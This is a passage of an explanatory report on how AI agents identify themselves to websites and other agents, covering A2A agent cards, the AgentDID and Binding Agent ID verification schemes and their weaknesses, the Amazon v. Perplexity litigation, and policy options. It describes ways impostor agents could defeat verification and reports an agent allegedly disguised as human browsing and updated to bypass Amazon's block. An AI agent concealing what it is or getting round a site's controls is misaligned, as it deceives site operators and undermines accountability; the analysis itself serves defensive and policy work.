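Before any of this, the traveller's agent has to find the booking agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, does this with an Agent Card, a file that the booking company publishes at a fixed place on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required contents, which include the agent's name, version, address, capabilities and skills. The provider's name, login requirements and signatures are optional.

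Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol came out in March 2026, according to specification.website. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that a company may sign its agent cards and that clients should check any signature they find. Each client's operator decides which signers to trust. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version of the card with no signature field.

To check a signed card, the client puts its contents into a standard order and removes spare spaces, so that differences in layout don't affect the check. It then fetches the signer's public key from an address supplied with the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. Because anyone can publish a key, the client must check that this address belongs to someone it trusts.

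AG2's *Card signing* explains that TLS secures only a connection, while a signature stays with the card when a client stores it or a directory passes it on. If someone changes the booking agent's address on a signed card to divert its customers, the signature check fails. If the card came unsigned from a directory, the traveller's agent might not notice the change.

But the booking agent's card is a public description, so an impostor can copy it and present it to the hotel. The hotel needs to authenticate the caller separately, and A2A leaves that to other protocols such as OAuth.

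The company also writes its own list of skills. *AgentDID* cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave showing that a malicious agent could win most of the tasks on offer by abusing its card, without faking its identity.

### AgentDID: credentials and a live test

*AgentDID* tries to verify such claims without one central identity provider. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which agents' owners create themselves. The booking company generates a key pair for its agent and registers the identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, where anyone can look it up and find the agent's public key. The company keeps a second, administrative key for changing the entry, so a thief who steals the agent's everyday key can't take over the identifier.

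The agent then collects verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a third party can check. An issuer tests the agent's tools, runs benchmarks and signs the results. Clients still have to trust issuers, although each client can choose which ones to accept.

When the traveller's agent meets the booking agent, it makes three checks:

- **Identity.** It sends a random number, and the booking agent returns its credentials and the number, signed with its private key. The traveller's agent looks up the public key, checks the signature, and makes sure that the credentials belong to this agent, are still valid and come from a trusted issuer.
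- **Readiness.** It sets a short task with a time limit, such as summarising a text, finding today's date and computing a hash. The result shows whether the booking agent is online and can use the required tools.
- **Context.** Both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one of them has lost or changed part of the history.

The random number prevents replays, but a clone with the agent's private key would still pass, so the scheme stops instance spoofing only while that key stays secret. An impostor could also forward the challenge to the real booking agent and return its signed reply, unless the reply specifies who asked for it.

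The state checks are also weaker than they seem. An agent could pass the readiness test by sending the task to a different model. The context check covers only the shared conversation, so it would miss malicious instructions that the booking agent had read elsewhere.

The prototype ran on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Across 100 registrations, the average wait was 15.37 seconds, and each registration would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. The three checks took about 13.5 seconds in total, whether one pair of agents ran them or 50 pairs ran them at once, so throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 completed runs per second. Blockchain queries accounted for most of the 6.5 seconds that the identity check took. These results are encouraging, but 50 pairs are a small test for a system meant to handle millions of agents. The experiments measured only speed and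 cost. The argument for security rests on a proof that assumes owners and issuers are honest, which would not hold for a scammer running their own agent.

The proof is weak for a model hosted elsewhere. The issuer is supposed to send a prompt and check the answer for a watermark that identifies the model. This requires a model with a suitable watermark, and the issuer checks only when it grants the credential, so the booking company could switch to a cheaper model the next day. The prototype's agents used hosted Qwen models, but the paper reports no test of the watermark check.

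### Binding Agent ID: proving which program ran

*Binding Agent ID* goes further by making the program part of the identifier, which combines a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's code, a hash of its configuration, the user's identifier and a name. The user registers it on a blockchain after an approved institution has verified their identity. Changing the code changes the fingerprint, so each new version needs a new entry.

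The agent supports its identity with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a program ran correctly without revealing the program's private data. The first proof covers a face check, in which software turns a camera image of the operator into 128 numbers and measures how closely they match a stored set. The second proof shows that the agent's configuration matches the blockchain entry. The agent then produces a proof for each turn of its work. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a step unnoticed.

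The prototype ran on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Stage | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face check | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The hotel could check the last proof in under a tenth of a second, but the agent would need about two minutes and 43 seconds to produce all five. That delay might be acceptable for a large payment but not for an ordinary room search. The paper's appendix describes the proofs as constant in size, at 150 to 250 KB, but in the test they grew by about 250 KB at every stage. Registering a user took 390,325 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and registering an agent took 507,763. At the prices assumed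 in *AgentDID*, those registrations would cost about $5.90 and $7.70.

This is the strongest defence here against instance spoofing in which a thief steals the booking agent's signing key and runs different code. The thief can't produce a valid proof because the code won't match the fingerprint, though an exact copy of the program and its configuration would. The face check is meant to stop a stranger from running such a copy, but the protocol as described doesn't prove that the new face data came from a camera. A thief with the configuration file could submit the face data stored in it as if it were new.

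The proof also doesn't cover a model running on someone else's server. The agent can prove that an answer came from, say, `api.openai.com` and that its own program used the answer unaltered, but it can't prove which model the server ran or what instructions that model received there. For that, the hotel would have to trust the hosting company.

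## Agents without identifiers, and who can require them

Signatures expose false identifiers, but a request with no identifier gives a website nothing to check. Even if most agents signed their requests, a missing signature wouldn't single out the rest, because people don't sign theirs either. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, of whom 600 are people and 400 are agents. If 100 agents sign, 300 of the 900 unsigned visitors are agents. If 390 sign, only 10 of the 610 unsigned visitors are agents. Those 10 may well be the agents with the most to hide, but blocking every unsigned visitor to stop them would also turn away 600 people.

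### How identifiers go missing

An AI-generated picture may have a watermark or a signed statement of origin when it leaves the deployer, but lose it later as people copy, edit and share the file. If someone deletes the statement, the picture looks like any other unmarked picture. Most unmarked pictures never had a mark. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of the 30 agents in their index support watermarking of the media they generate, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person made the picture.

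When an agent's web requests carry no identifier, the usual reason is that the deployer attaches none. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its requests, though several large companies have since started signing theirs. Twenty-one of the agents had no documented disclosure, and 16 had no clear public statement on how they access websites, including whether they obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that bots should avoid. The six agents that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser also connect from home or local IP addresses, so their addresses don't identify them either. Still, each of these agents has a company behind it that a website or government can pressure.

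An agent that the user runs has no such company. The user can download an agent and run it on a home computer or a rented server, or combine systems from several deployers so that no deployer sees the whole system. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could do this to avoid detection by the authorities. Many users will have innocent reasons, such as privacy. Users can sign requests with their own keys, but no deployer vouches for them.

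When an agent runs inside the user's browser, a company writes the software, but the requests come from the user's own computer and use the user's own login. The company could make the browser label its automated requests. Signing them is harder, because the user can copy a private key stored on their computer. If the company gave each installation a separate key, it could at least cancel a misused one. The best-known legal dispute over identification concerns an agent of this kind.

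### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the company covertly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon had told Perplexity that all AI agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet was not permitted there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to bypass it.

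Amazon therefore wanted agents to identify themselves and to stay away when told to. Perplexity replied that Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. On that view, the shopper is the visitor, and there is no separate agent to identify. Amazon answered that the Assistant does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper.

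Advertising is also at stake, and Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from it in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts. Amazon argued that it had needed new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic. It has blocked dozens of outside agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, while building its own shopping assistant.

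Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent is easier to understand given that Amazon shut out ChatGPT even though OpenAI signs its agent's requests. An identifier makes it easier to hold an agent responsible, but also easier to exclude a competitor's agent. That doesn't justify disguising an agent, since a shop investigating a bad order has good reason to want to know whether a person or a program placed it.

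In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order later that month and threw it out on 4 August.

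The appeal turned on the word "access". Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the court understood the technology:

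1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back navigation instructions.
4. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not by itself access. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

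*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Comet has to identify itself.

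Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details, although Meta says the agent cannot see passwords.

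Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions the shoppers had agreed to. The block shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that carries no identifier, and that the contract binds the shopper most directly. Meta may get less help than Perplexity from the August ruling, because Muse runs on Meta's servers rather than the shopper's computer.

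Contract terms have their own drawbacks. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that websites need some legal power to fend off hostile traffic, but expects them to claim too much. If more websites set conditions on access, people could unknowingly expose themselves to legal claims by not checking the rules of every site they visit.

### Refusing or slowing unidentified agents

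A website can refuse requests without going to court if they have no identifier, or if their identifier lacks certain guarantees, such as evidence that the agent is secure. But refusal works only against agents the site can recognise, and a site that mistakes human customers for agents will block them too.

Chan and colleagues recommend a milder approach in *IDs for AI Systems*. Companies that let AI systems make financial transactions could slow down agents without IDs, but should still admit them. Suppose the booking site allows each unidentified visitor one request every five seconds, or 720 an hour. A person comparing flights would barely notice, while a program collecting 10,000 fares would need almost 14 hours. The site doesn't have to work out which visitors are agents. The limit is less effective against somebody who controls many accounts, and it doesn't stop an agent from making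 a single fraudulent purchase.

A site can also reward agents for identifying themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, if they present an ID, which the site could then use to track abuse. This reward loses its value as agents learn to solve the puzzles, a possibility they also raise.

### Compute providers, liability and disclosure law

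Compute providers can require identifiers for some agents that have no deployer. Businesses usually rent machines, which is often cheaper than owning them, and a user who runs a vast number of agents needs a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues argue that such a large deployment is more worrying and easier to notice. The company renting out the machines could make identifiers a condition of service, but it would have to distinguish agents from other heavy computing, which may require looking more closely at what its customers are doing. This requirement would not cover a single agent on a laptop or Comet's requests, which come from shoppers' own computers.

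Liability could give deployers a reason to attach identifiers voluntarily. If a court presumed that a deployer was responsible for harm whenever its agent had concealed what it was, leaving the identifier off would become expensive. This could work against a company such as Meta or Perplexity, but it would do little about an anonymous agent, because the victim needs some kind of identifier to find out whom to sue.

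The Ninth Circuit's ruling weakens the incentive under hacking law, since it treats the user as the one who gains access. But Goldman thinks it also gives courts a reason to examine what the software company does to help its users. Past some point, that help would make the company the responsible party. Until courts define that point, deployers can't easily tell whether labelling their agents would reduce their legal risk.

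The European Union's AI Act imposes a direct duty to disclose, but for a different purpose. Article 50(1) requires the "provider" of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

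Article 50(1) is about informing people. If the traveller's agent telephones a hotel, the receptionist should learn that the caller is an AI system, but the article doesn't require an identifier when the same agent fills in the hotel's online booking form. Chan and colleagues add that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one, so they may be unable to judge its weaknesses or seek redress if it harms them.

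### What a requirement would cost

If websites admitted only agents from deployers they recognised, users would depend on those few companies, which could raise prices, refuse customers or decide what an agent may do. Websites would block people running their own agents, however well those agents behaved. Staufer and colleagues list seven agents whose developers publish the underlying framework for others to use, and such a rule would make those frameworks much less useful.

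Identifiers also make surveillance easier. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents do most of a person's errands, information about the agents nearly amounts to information about the person. Everything an agent does passes through its deployer, so agents may be easier to monitor than people, and a government or deployer could abuse that access.

Websites could track people too. If the traveller's agent shows the same instance identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a job site, the three can combine their records. The deployer could prevent this by giving each site a different identifier and keeping the list that connects them. OpenID Connect already allows something similar for ordinary logins. But with different identifiers, the pharmacy could no longer see an incident at the airline, and the deployer would still hold the complete record.

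Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see such records and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator who wanted a named user's records would have to show a compelling need or get approval from an independent adjudicator. Another option is a data trust, where users or their representatives decide how others may use the information. These safeguards help with records that somebody already holds, but they don't help a user who runs their own agent get into the website.

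### Free certificates and narrower requirements

One answer to lockout is a free, automatic certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates after its software checks that the applicant controls the site's domain. A similar service could let people who run their own agents prove control of a domain and receive a certificate within minutes, with no application form or minimum volume of traffic. Websites could then recognise the agent on later visits without a large deployer vouching for it.

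HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, is an encouraging but limited precedent for agent identifiers. Chan and colleagues note that it became normal without central enforcement, because people understood its security benefits and browser makers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. But encryption benefits both the visitor and the website, whereas a shopper whose agent identifies itself to Amazon may find the agent blocked. Free certificates also don't stop scammers who switch domains.

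Another answer is to require identifiers only where a mistake could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified for actions such as financial transactions and contacting real people. The booking site could let any agent search for flights but require an identifier before it pays. The US regulator of futures markets set a precedent by collecting identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. Under this approach most browsing would stay anonymous. But a threshold set for each action would miss harm that builds up from many small actions, as when an agent copies a site's prices all day.

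A website can also limit the action itself. The booking site could cap the number of unpaid reservations per account, and a bank could hold an unusual payment until the cardholder confirms it. These limits apply equally to a person, an honest agent, an agent under an attacker's control and a browser agent using its owner's login. They can inconvenience human customers, and a cap per account is weak against somebody with many accounts. They also don't help an investigator find out who was behind a fraudulent booking that stayed within the limits.
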